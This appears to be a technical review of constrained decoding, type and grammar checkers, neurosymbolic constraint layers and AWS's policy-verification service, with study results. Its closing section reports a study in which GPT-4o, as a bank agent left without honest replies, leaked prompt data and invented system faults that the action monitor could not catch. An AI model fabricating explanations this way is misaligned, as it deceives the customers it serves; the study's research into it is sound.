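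CRANE also did best on a test of translating English statements into formal logic. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.3% with CRANE, 39.4% with a mask throughout, and 32.0% with free reasoning and no mask. Here even masking throughout beat unmasked reasoning, because the grammar allowed reasoning in comments and only 57% of the unmasked translations compiled.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The simplest remedy is to put the reasoning field before the answer field in the schema and enforce that order. This would have prevented the failure that Tam and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it doesn't help every task. When Schall and de Melo added a "thinking" field before the answer on SQuAD, all eleven models got worse, with Phi-3 falling from 63.2% to 36.8%. The answers there are usually short passages copied from the text, so reasoning helps less. If their 64-token limit on SQuAD replies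 still applied, the reasoning may also have left too few tokens for the answer.

Another option is to let the model answer in plain text and convert the result in a second call. Tam and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same accuracy as plain text for most models, though the conversion occasionally introduced errors. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar method, in which the model writes an unrestricted draft and then converts it to the required format. A second call takes extra time and tokens. Turning on the mask partway through a single reply adds less overhead (fewer than 15 tokens in tests by Nguyen and colleagues), but it requires access to the model's next-token probabilities unless the provider offers the feature.

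### Valid output with the wrong meaning

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured separately whether outputs matched their schemas and whether their content was right. Chavan tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 hand-made tasks, including extracting data from receipts and writing function calls. Without a mask, 78.6% to 100% of outputs matched the schema, depending on the model. With a mask from either Outlines or XGrammar, all outputs matched.

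Content also improved, but not always to a perfect score.

| Model | Content score, no mask | Content score with XGrammar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The mask eliminated type errors. On the receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The mask forced them to write numbers, and the numbers were right. The masked 1B model did better than the unmasked 3B model, but not better than the masked 3B model. With only 14 tasks and one run of each, a single task can change a model's score by up to seven points, so small differences in the table mean little.

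Models still made errors of understanding under constrained decoding. One task asked for two function calls, to search the web and then send an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without a mask, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one call. Requiring two calls would have forced the model to write a second one, but would not have ensured that the email made sense. With XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B produced both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because the scoring checked only that the required arguments were present.

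## What happens when the rules themselves are wrong?

A checker can be incomplete (it rejects valid outputs) or unsound (it accepts invalid ones). Incompleteness is harder to notice, because everything that gets through is valid.

Biagiola and colleagues describe both errors using three sets of programs:

- the programs the model is reasonably likely to write;
- the programs the checker accepts;
- the programs that are actually valid.

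The checker's errors do harm only on programs that the model writes. Suppose the valid programs are those of Java 25, but the checker accepts only those of Java 8, a much older version. The checker is very incomplete, but this does no harm if the model writes only Java 8. Similarly, an unsound checker does no harm if the model never writes the invalid programs that the checker would accept.

A token-by-token checker for a complicated type system can't be both sound and complete, so Biagiola and colleagues recommend giving up completeness, then reducing the damage by extending the checker or retraining the model.

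### A checker that rejects working programs

They measured this damage in TypeScript with the type-constrained checker described in the second section. The checker does not support several features that TypeScript allows: imports, user-defined types, some type inference, and forward references (calls to functions defined later in the program).

Six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote solutions to the 159 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks with tests. Each model attempted every problem ten times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. A program that was unfinished after 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens counted as a failure. The table shows results at the lowest temperature, 0.1.

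| Model | Passed tests, no mask | Passed tests, masked | Compiled, no mask | Compiled, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |

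Every model passed more tests without the mask. The same was true at the other temperatures and on MBPP, a second problem set, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for Gemma-2-2B and CodeLlama-34B on HumanEval at the highest temperature.

For four of the six models, the mask even lowered the share of programs that compiled, which it was meant to raise. With Qwen-2.5-32B, 3.5% of masked programs ran out of tokens or time, compared with none of the unmasked ones, and the checker crashed on some others. This model's test score fell by ten points, about seven from programs that no longer compiled and three from programs that compiled but did the wrong thing.

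Biagiola and colleagues tested how often the checker was at fault by running it on 4,231 HumanEval programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without a mask and that compiled. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

One of these programs counts the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) from 1 to *n*. Without the mask, the model wrote a loop that calls `isPalindrome(i)` and defined `isPalindrome` below it. The checker recognizes only the names defined so far, so after the letters "is" it blocks "Palindrome". With the mask, the model completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then tried to write the palindrome test in a helper called `isN`, which the program never calls. The program compiles but gives wrong counts. In other cases, the forced `isNaN` made the model repeat itself until it reached the limit.

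A complete mask would have allowed `isPalindrome`, because a later definition could still make the program valid. Biagiola and colleagues argue that a checker can't enforce forward references token by token without sometimes revising earlier choices.

Most of the damage occurred on a minority of problems. At the lowest temperature, the model assigned significantly lower probability to the masked programs than to the unmasked ones on about 22% of problems, and there was no meaningful difference on 76%. Where both methods produced a correct program, the probabilities were almost identical.

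### Why the same checker had earlier shown gains

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, the paper by Mündler and colleagues that introduced this checker, reports the opposite result. All six models passed more tests with the mask on both HumanEval and MBPP. Qwen2.5-32B's pass rate on HumanEval, for instance, rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. On average, pass rates rose in relative terms by 3.5% for programs written from a description, 5.0% for programs translated from Python, and 37% for repairs of programs that hadn't compiled. The mask also removed more than half of the compilation errors in the first two tasks. A perfect syntax mask would have removed fewer than a tenth of the compilation errors in programs written from a description, because most of those errors were type errors.

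The two studies used the checker differently. Because the checker covers only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues first generated every program without it, then used it as a mask only to regenerate those that failed to compile. A program that compiled with a forward reference therefore never went through the checker. Qwen2.5-32B had 17 failures among 636 HumanEval programs, so the mask affected less than 3% of its results. Across both problem sets, the mask turned 21 of this model's failures into programs that compiled, and 15 of those passed their tests.

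Their procedure reasonably estimates what a complete checker would achieve, since such a checker would not change a program that already compiles. But it doesn't show what happens when a developer simply turns this mask on, which Biagiola and colleagues tested. Together, the results favour compiling the finished program first and using an incomplete mask only as a fallback, which requires a second generation for each program that fails to compile.

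The fallback worked well when the model was close to a correct program. In one case, DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function that returned a value only from inside a loop, although TypeScript requires a value on every path. The mask blocked the function from ending there, and the model added `return 1`, which fixed the error. In a less successful case, the mask stopped CodeLlama 34B from calling `.sort` on a number, which has no such operation. The model generated `.toString` instead and then kept adding calls without finishing the program.

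### Small gaps in a complete checker

TypeScript is too complicated for anyone to vary the checker's completeness in a controlled way, so Biagiola and colleagues also tested TOML, a simple format for settings files. They wrote a grammar that accepts every valid TOML file, then made four incomplete versions, each forbidding something harmless. The task was to write a file from each of 100 descriptions, with ten runs per description. The table shows how often the result matched the reference file exactly.

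| Rule | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No dotted keys (`a.b = 1`) | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before `=` | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar raised the 2B model's score by 54% in relative terms and the 32B model's by 2.5%, or one percentage point. The 80B model gained nothing because it already made almost no syntax errors.

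How much a mask helps also depends on which errors the model makes. A TOML file may not define the same key twice, but a grammar can't express this rule, so the complete checker is unsound and accepts files that break it. Without a mask, Gemma-2-2B produced 411 invalid files out of 1,000, only 19 of them with conflicting keys. Qwen-2.5-32B produced 102 invalid files, but 66 of them had conflicting keys, so the mask could prevent only about a third of its errors.

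Forbidding comments or dotted keys did no harm, but forbidding the space before the equals sign lowered the 80B model's score from 62.5% to 1.9%, even though `port= 80` means the same as `port = 80`. Almost all of the loss came from unfinished outputs rather than wrong settings, as 97% of outputs reached the limit of 60 seconds or 512 tokens.

This resembles the leading-space problem in the second section, where the mask forbade the token the model would normally use. Forbidding all optional spaces hurt the 2B and 80B models less than forbidding just one, possibly because `port=80` is a common style and `port= 80` is not. But the 32B model showed the reverse, so this explanation is at best partial.

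### Training the model to fit the checker

Developers can also change the model instead of the checker. Biagiola and colleagues selected the problems, about a quarter of each problem set, on which less than 10% of a model's programs passed the TypeScript checker. They then fine-tuned the model on these problems with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if the checker accepted a program and 0 otherwise.

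With the mask on, Qwen-2.5-32B's score rose from 72.3% to 77.6% on HumanEval and from 70.1% to 76.3% on MBPP. Timeouts on HumanEval fell from 3.5% to 0.4%. The model still scored higher without the mask, at 82.0% on HumanEval and 80.1% on MBPP.

Gemma-2-2B's masked score on HumanEval hardly changed (32.0% to 32.1%), while its unmasked score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The gap was no longer significant, but mainly because the model had got worse without the mask. Biagiola and colleagues blame the reward, which gives full marks to a program that compiles but does the wrong thing, such as the one with `isNaN`. The training problems came from the same sets as the test problems, so the benefit on new problems may be smaller.

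### Turning a policy document into rules

A checker for TypeScript can at least be compared with the official compiler. For a company's refund policy, there is usually only a document written for people, and somebody has to translate it into rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works:

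1. The service splits the document into passages. For each passage, a language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes them as variables and rules. If the rules contain a formal error, the model receives the error message and tries again.
2. The service merges variables with similar meanings and combines all the rules into one policy model.
3. Staff can read the rules in structured English, test them on sample questions and correct them. This step is optional.
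4. When a chatbot answers a customer's question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion. By default, the check continues only if all three translations agree in meaning.
5. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together, compares the conclusion with the rules. The verdict is "valid" if the conclusion must be true, "invalid" if it must be false, and "satisfiable" if it could be either.

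Only the last step is exact, but it can still be useful. Suppose a park charges $50 for admission, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot wrongly replies that this isn't enough. Paying entirely in cash would cost $35.75, which is $37.50 less 40%, plus the $10 fee and tax. But visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar of admission if they accept a lower discount of 25%. The admission fee is then $38.125. The senior can cover $15 of it with credit that costs $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The solver found this option and returned "satisfiable", while two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer.

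*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) applies a design like that of *Think Before You Act* to contracts. A language model answers small questions about the relevant clauses, and a program applies the policy's rules to the answers.

### Where the meaning gets lost

An and colleagues had the service translate an airline's refund policy and found several kinds of error. The policy begins with a general statement that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. The service translated both statements as rules without exceptions, so the rules contradict each other for these passengers. When the chatbot correctly said that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund, the service rejected the answer as "impossible".

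That verdict was wrong about the passenger but helpful to the developer, because it pointed to the two conflicting rules. The solver has to look for contradictions first, because every statement follows logically from a contradiction. A checker that tested only whether the conclusion follows would have approved any answer about this passenger.

Some of the ambiguity was in the document itself. Passengers may get a refund if the departure is at least five hours late, but the document doesn't make clear whether this includes those who waited and travelled anyway. No translation can settle this, so the airline has to decide what it meant.

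The translation can also leave out facts that matter. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may return "valid". The three translators may all miss this because they use the same incomplete list of variables.

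Testing finds only errors that change the verdict in a test case. The park's policy defines a senior as someone over 65. If the translation uses "65 or over", only visitors who are exactly 65 get the wrong result. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites separate research on similar mistranslations, in which the solver still returns the expected verdict.

People also find it hard to check formal rules by reading them. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied policies that determine who may use which parts of a cloud system. On the hardest part of a task reviewing policy changes, participants were right 39% of the time without the tool being tested and 93% of the time with it. The tool computes which requests a policy allows and summarises them in readable form. It uses a language model to simplify the summary, but measures how well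 the simplified version matches the policy and discards it if the match is too poor.

### How accurate the translated rules are

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The closest figure from An and colleagues is 99.4%, which they call soundness. They define this as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that rejects every answer scores 100%. A sound checker, as the first section uses the term, makes no wrong approvals.

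The researchers tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents three times each, using automatically translated rules that nobody had corrected. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 concerned correct answers and 558 concerned answers that the service should not approve.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
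| The same, with one translation instead of three | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 92.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 89.2% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 98.7% |

The service approved only 15% of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. Its overall accuracy was 42.4%, while approving every answer would have scored 67%. LINC, an earlier research system that also translates text into logic, made only one wrong approval but failed to produce a verdict in 696 cases.

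An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that in finance or health care a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong rejection, which only sends the answer back for revision or to a member of staff. This is reasonable, and only LINC made fewer wrong approvals than their service. But a business that used the uncorrected rules would have had to revise or review almost 90% of the answers. The language model judge approved more than three times as many correct answers, and its approvals were nearly as reliable, so the better choice depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong rejection.

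After staff spent several person-hours correcting the airline policy's rules by hand, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 out of 18, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. These numbers are small, and the staff had run some of the tests while making the corrections, though about a third were new. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces tools that automate part of this work.

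Revision also raised the share of answers judged valid. In tests on six businesses' policies, which people had already vetted, a language model revised answers up to three times using the service's feedback, and the share rose from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged validity, and repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to be approved. However, An and colleagues had an outside check for 14 questions, which human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents. After up to ten revisions, the service wrongly approved an answer to one of them, while three other methods approved answers to all 14.

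The main test used artificial wrong answers, made by removing conditions or reversing conclusions, which may differ from the errors chatbots make in practice. The test set isn't public, and there seems to be no independent evaluation of the service. According to AWS, the service only returns a verdict, so the developer has to write the code that blocks an answer.

### Rules too weak to single out the right answer

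A rule can be a faithful translation and still allow wrong answers, as the birth-year pattern in the second section allowed 99 wrong years. Such a rule causes a further problem when a neural network learns from it. In some systems, a network turns raw data into symbols, such as images into digits, and a rule connects the symbols to a known result, such as their sum. Developers train the network on the results alone, so if several sets of symbols satisfy the rule, the network may learn a wrong set. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

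In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give an example with four kinds of image that should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, in that order. The rules require the first and fourth to add up to 3, and the second and third to add up to 3. If each kind of image must have a different digit, eight assignments satisfy these rules. The digits 0 and 3 can go to either pair of images, and the digits within each pair can be in either order, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 assignments.

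A network that reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1 always gets both sums right, so a filter that enforces the rules never rejects its output. The error appears only when someone uses the network for a different sum, such as adding two images of a 1, where it returns 4 instead of 2.

Training may also hide the ambiguity. Ideally, the network's output would show that the second and third images could be either 1 and 2 or 2 and 1. But many of these systems predict each symbol independently, so a network that gave each image a one-half probability of being 1 and a one-half probability of being 2 would also give 1 and 1 a probability of one quarter, which breaks the rule. It can satisfy the rule every time only by assigning all the probability to one reading of the pair. Takemura and colleagues credit van Krieken and colleagues with showing in 2025 that this independence assumption prevents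 networks from representing uncertainty properly.

A few labelled examples can solve the problem. Labelling the second kind of image as 1 means the third must be 2, which leaves two possible assignments. (Takemura and colleagues say four, which is the number if different images may share a digit.) Labelling the first as 0 leaves only the intended assignment. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives.

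Checking that no two symbols can be swapped doesn't rule out other valid assignments. Suppose three images stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the image before it, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two digits breaks the rules, but moving all three one step around the circle doesn't, so three assignments are valid.

Takemura and colleagues instead use a logic solver to search for every assignment that satisfies the rules. Deciding whether only one exists is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But the search needs only the rules and the intended assignment, so a developer can run it before training anything. It also reports an error if the intended assignment breaks a rule, which means the rules exclude the right answer.

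## What happens when the rules and the model disagree?

When a model's output breaks a hard rule, the filter has to replace it, and the rule usually allows several replacements. Suppose an image classifier reports every label that scores above 0.5, and it gives a photo 0.8 for "cat" and 0.3 for "animal". It reports "cat" but not "animal", which breaks the rule that every cat is an animal.

The system can satisfy the rule by raising "animal" to 0.8, in which case it reports both labels, or by lowering "cat" to 0.3, in which case it reports neither. Each repair changes one score by 0.5. The first is right if the photo shows a cat, and the second is right if it shows a cat-shaped cushion. If it shows a dog, both scores were wrong and the answer should be "animal" alone. The rule allows all three answers, so it isn't enough to identify which scores were wrong.

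The model's scores offer some help. If we treat them as independent probabilities, we can multiply them to get the probability of each combination.

| Combination | Probability | After removing the forbidden one |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, not animal (forbidden) | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0 |
| Cat and animal | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Animal, not cat | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.14 |

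"Cat and animal" is the most probable valid answer, but the model gave it a probability of only 0.24.

### Six ways to settle a conflict

| Response | Result for the cat photo | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best allowed candidate | "Cat and animal" | Valid, if any candidate is | The winner may be very improbable |
| Move to the nearest valid output (projection) | Both scores become 0.55 | Valid, if the rules can all hold | The nearest output may not be the right one |
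| Reject and retry with a reason | The model tries again, knowing that cats are animals | Valid, if an attempt passes | The model repeats the mistake, or writes whatever will pass |
| Use a safe default | No labels | Always finishes, and valid if the default is | The system discards what the model got right |
| Abstain or ask a person | Someone looks at the photo | No invalid output from the system | Delay and cost |
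| Apply a weighted penalty | Possibly still "cat, not animal" | None | A confident model outweighs the penalty |

A safe default has to comply with the rules in every situation. Refusing to pay is a safe default for an agent that handles invoices, but it stops being safe if someone adds a rule that the agent must pay by a deadline.

With a penalty, the result depends on how the penalty compares with the model's confidence. Suppose the system halves the probability of any combination that breaks the rule. The forbidden combination then has a probability of 0.28, still higher than the 0.24 for "cat and animal". Dividing by three instead brings it below 0.24. But on another photo, where the scores are 0.95 for "cat" and 0.1 for "animal", the forbidden combination starts at 0.855. Dividing by three leaves it at 0.285, still above the 0.095 for "cat and animal".

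Developers more often apply penalties during training, with mixed results. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) trained networks to find the shortest path through a small grid. Without a penalty, only 7.0% of the network's answers were valid paths. One penalty raised this to 75.2% and a more elaborate one to 91.6%, which still left about one answer in twelve invalid.

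Min and Azizan found that a penalty didn't help in a test where a network had to keep its output out of certain regions, including on some inputs outside its training range. The average violation was 0.60 without the penalty and 0.69 with it. A penalty is reasonable for a preference, or for a rule with unknown exceptions.

### Removing the invalid combinations

Constraint layers, such as HardNet from the first section, are filters at the end of a network that replace its scores with ones that satisfy the rules. Training signals can pass back through most of these layers, so developers can train the network with the layer in place.

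The semantic probabilistic layer, from 2022, is an early general design that Ahmed and colleagues explain with the same cat-and-animal rule. The layer computes the exact conditional distribution by dividing the probability of each valid combination by the total probability of all valid combinations. This calculation is infeasible for ordinary language models. The last column of the first table shows the result for the cat photo. The layer needs no definition of "nearest" because it doesn't move the output.

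The calculation is feasible because the layer represents both the probabilities and the rules as circuits, which are networks of sums and products that share intermediate results. If the two circuits have compatible structures, the layer can compute the total in time proportional to the product of their sizes, but a complicated rule may need an enormous circuit. The layer can also learn that certain labels tend to occur together, which the independent scores in the cat example can't represent.

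The layer guarantees that every combination with a probability above zero is valid. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on maps from the video game Warcraft II, where a network takes an image of a 12×12 grid and marks the route from corner to corner with the lowest total weight. The network alone matched the reference route on 55.0% of maps and produced a connected route on 56.9%. Adding the layer raised these figures to 78.2% and 100%, but accuracy on individual parts of the route fell slightly, from 97.7% to 96.3%. The layer always returns a complete route, which can differ from the reference in many places while having almost the same total weight.

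### Moving to the nearest valid numbers

HardNet, the layer by Min and Azizan, handles rules about quantities. For a single linear rule, "nearest" means the shortest straight-line distance. If the rule is that *a*·*y* may not exceed *b*, and the network's output is *f*, the layer returns

*f* − *a* × max(0, *a*·*f* − *b*) / ‖*a*‖².

The cat rule becomes "cat minus animal may not exceed 0", so *a* is (1, −1) and *b* is 0. The excess is 0.5, and the layer splits it equally, lowering "cat" by 0.25 and raising "animal" by 0.25. Both end at 0.55, so the system reports a cat and an animal. If the scores had been 0.6 and 0.3, both would have ended at 0.45 and the system would have reported neither. Whether the system reports both labels or neither therefore depends on the threshold, which is unrelated to the rule or the distance.

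With several rules, finding the nearest point generally requires a slow search, so HardNet uses a formula that gives a valid point but not always the nearest one. It brings each broken rule exactly to its limit and leaves the quantities in the other rules unchanged. As a result, a rule that the output already satisfies can decide the answer. Suppose a developer adds the rule that "animal" may not exceed 1, which the photo already satisfies. The formula keeps "animal" at 0.3 and lowers "cat" to 0.3, so the system reports neither label. If the developer instead adds the rule that "cat" may not exceed 1, the formula keeps "cat" at 0.8 and raises "animal" to 0.8.

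The guarantee requires that the rules can all be satisfied at once for every input and that no rule is a combination of the others. There therefore can't be more rules than outputs, although each rule can set both an upper and a lower limit. Min and Azizan also prove that networks with the layer can approximate any function that obeys the rules and that networks without the layer could approximate.

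The HardNet paper tests its layer on optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, where a lower score is better. A conventional solver reached −14.28 in 1,182 milliseconds. The network with HardNet reached −14.10 in 6.7 milliseconds and broke no rules. A network trained with penalties took 0.4 milliseconds but reached only −13.13 and missed all 50 equations by a small amount.

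In another test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid two obstacles at the lowest cost.

| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with penalties | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |
| Nearest safe action at every step, no training | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |

With the trained network, which could plan for the correction, obeying the rule raised the cost by about 8% compared with the penalty method. Simply replacing each unsafe action with the nearest safe one almost doubled the cost, because that method stays close to a controller designed without considering the obstacles.

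*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) provides ready-made layers for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. The developer writes the rules in a text file, one per line, as linear inequalities or logical clauses. The layer guarantees that the output follows these rules for every input, and developers can train with it or attach it to a finished model.

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) describes layers of this family as clamping each score into an allowed interval, so "nearest" applies to one score at a time. If such a layer fixes "cat" at 0.8, the interval for "animal" is 0.8 to 1, and the layer raises any lower "animal" score to 0.8. If it fixes "animal" at 0.3 instead, it lowers any higher "cat" score to 0.3.

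One of PiShield's example files has the labels "traffic light", "red", "yellow" and "green", and requires every traffic light to have exactly one colour. The requirement is written as four clauses, each of the form "this is not a traffic light, or …". If a network labels a traffic light both red and green, a layer could therefore satisfy the requirement by removing either one of the colours or the "traffic light" label.

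With the layer in place during training, average scores rose from 0.225 to 0.241 for predicting gene functions, from 0.288 to 0.303 for detecting road events under 243 rules, and from 0.430 to 0.458 for generating synthetic tables. These are relative gains of only 5–7%, though Stoian and colleagues call them major improvements.

### Correcting one label at a time

Casper, the layer by Konathala and colleagues, is for problems made up of many multiple-choice questions, such as which digit belongs in each cell of a Sudoku. It goes through the questions in an order the developer sets. If the model's top answer is compatible with the answers already fixed, the layer keeps it. Otherwise, the layer changes the model's probabilities for that question just enough to put an allowed answer on top, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

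For example, a model gives 0.3 to yellow, 0.5 to a second colour and 0.2 to a third, but the rule requires yellow. The layer returns 0.405 for yellow, 0.395 for the second colour and 0.2 for the third. The 0.405 can't be read as the probability of yellow, since the rule leaves yellow as the only possibility.

Computing the smallest change exactly is slow, so Casper uses an approximation. Konathala and colleagues prove that the exact and approximate versions both select the allowed answer with the highest original probability. The projection therefore gives the same final answer as taking the best allowed candidate for each question in turn, and the adjusted probabilities matter mainly for training.

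The order of the questions can therefore decide the outcome. If Casper starts with "cat", it keeps "yes" (0.8), so "animal" must also be "yes". If it starts with "animal", it keeps "no" (0.7), so "cat" must also be "no". Both results obey the rule, but the second, "neither", has a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.24 for "cat and animal".

Konathala and colleagues prove that the output obeys the rules for any model, input and order, as long as all the rules can be satisfied at once. They also used Warcraft maps, including larger 30×30 grids. In the table, a path counts as cheapest if no other path has a lower cost.

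| Method | Cheapest, 12×12 | Valid, 12×12 | Cheapest, 30×30 | Valid, 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 59.7% | 62.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| CCN+, run through PiShield | 74.2% | 100% | too slow | too slow |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | too slow | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| Casper, added after training | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% | 100% |
| Casper, in training and in use | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% | 100% |
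| Casper, in training only | 57.8% | 60.5% | 5.7% | 9.4% |

The semantic probabilistic layer handled 12×12 maps in 2022. It failed here because of a different way of encoding the paths and a limit of five seconds per training example, so the failure doesn't prove that the method can't do the task.

Nearly all of Casper's benefit came from enforcing the rules while the model was running. A network trained with Casper's rule-enforcing layer and then run without it did about as well as one that had never had the layer, so it hadn't learned to follow the rules on its own. Developers can therefore add the layer to an existing model without retraining it.

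On the large maps, every path was valid, but about 88% were not the lowest-cost path. For real route planning, it is probably better to have the network estimate the cost of each square and let a standard shortest-path algorithm find the route. Konathala and colleagues call that approach strong but left it out because they wanted the network to predict the path itself.

Casper also handled sums of up to 1,024 handwritten digits, while the other exact methods were too slow at 16. The rule in this task requires the reported total to equal the sum of the digits. A network that reads 99.5% of digits correctly would read all 1,024 correctly only 0.6% of the time, so a total can obey the rule and still be wrong because the network misread some digits.

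On Sudoku puzzles with handwritten clues, a neural solver with Casper completed 66.0% of boards correctly, compared with 25.2% for the best competing method. The final system also blanks out doubtful cells and has a conventional logic program fill them in. With that step, the gap was smaller, at 84.7% compared with 81.0%.

### Dead ends

A system that fixes one answer at a time can reach a dead end, where earlier choices leave no valid option for a later one. Suppose we add a third label, "toy", and the rule that a toy is not an animal. If the system accepts "cat" and then "toy", the label "animal" must be both present and absent.

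One remedy is backtracking. The system returns to its most recent choice, tries the next-best option, and goes further back if that fails too. Here it would drop "toy" and continue. With a finite number of combinations, backtracking always finds a valid one if any exists, but it may have to try a huge number of them. It also works only for choices that have no effect yet, so an agent can use it to revise a draft but not to take back a payment.

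Casper avoids backtracking by deriving the missing rules beforehand. It works from the last question to the first. To eliminate "animal", it combines "a cat is an animal" with "a toy is not an animal" and derives "nothing is both a cat and a toy". At run time, once the system has accepted "cat", the derived rule forbids "toy" immediately. This gives the same result as backtracking in the same order, but the heavy computation happens once instead of for every input.

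This preparation can still take impractically long. Let *w* be the largest number of earlier questions with which any one question shares a rule, including derived rules. With *r* rules, *n* questions and at most *k* answers each, the time needed is at most proportional to (*r* + *n*) × *k*^(*w*+1). With yes-or-no questions, the last factor is 2,048 when *w* is 10 and about 2 trillion when *w* is 40. The order of the questions affects *w*, so a developer may have to choose between an order that is quick to prepare and one that gives better answers.

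### Rules that contradict each other

Backtracking can't help when no output satisfies all the rules. Casper's preparation step detects this before the system receives any input and reports an error.

That check finds only rule sets that no output could ever satisfy, but most real contradictions affect only particular cases. In the airline policy from the previous section, the rule against refunds conflicted with an exception for passengers who were denied boarding. These rules can still pass the check because they can be satisfied for every other passenger. To find such a conflict in advance, a developer has to use the solver to determine whether any possible case has no acceptable answer, which is a harder problem.

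Developers who know about a conflict can rewrite the rules or rank them. If the refund exceptions outrank the general rule, the passenger gets the refund. The lower-ranked rule is then guaranteed to hold only when no higher one overrides it. The ranking can also be wrong, and no solver can detect that, because the right order depends on what the airline intended.

### An agent with no honest reply left

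*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) tested what a language model does when its instructions leave it no acceptable reply. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played a bank's customer-service agent. It had to help with a billing question, but a finite automaton blocked the step that would have displayed the bill. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer.

The researchers removed the agent's honest options in stages. By level 5 of their scale, it had no billing data and was not supposed to admit to being an AI. At level 6 it could no longer cite bank policy, and at level 7 it was forbidden to retract anything it had said.

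In 360 turns at the four mildest levels, the agent invented no system faults. Instead, it revealed data from its prompt 62 times and stepped out of its role 26 times, so it often broke one instruction to satisfy another.

The researchers then ran eight sessions of 60 turns each, half at level 5 and half at level 7. In six of them, the agent invented system faults, starting between turn 11 and turn 32. It did so in 1 to 30 turns per affected session, and in more than five turns in four of them. In one reply, the agent blamed a slow hand-off between the customer records and a billing module. The prompt mentioned no billing module, only a records screen that was still loading. The automaton can't prevent such replies because it checks the agent's actions, not whether its explanations are true.

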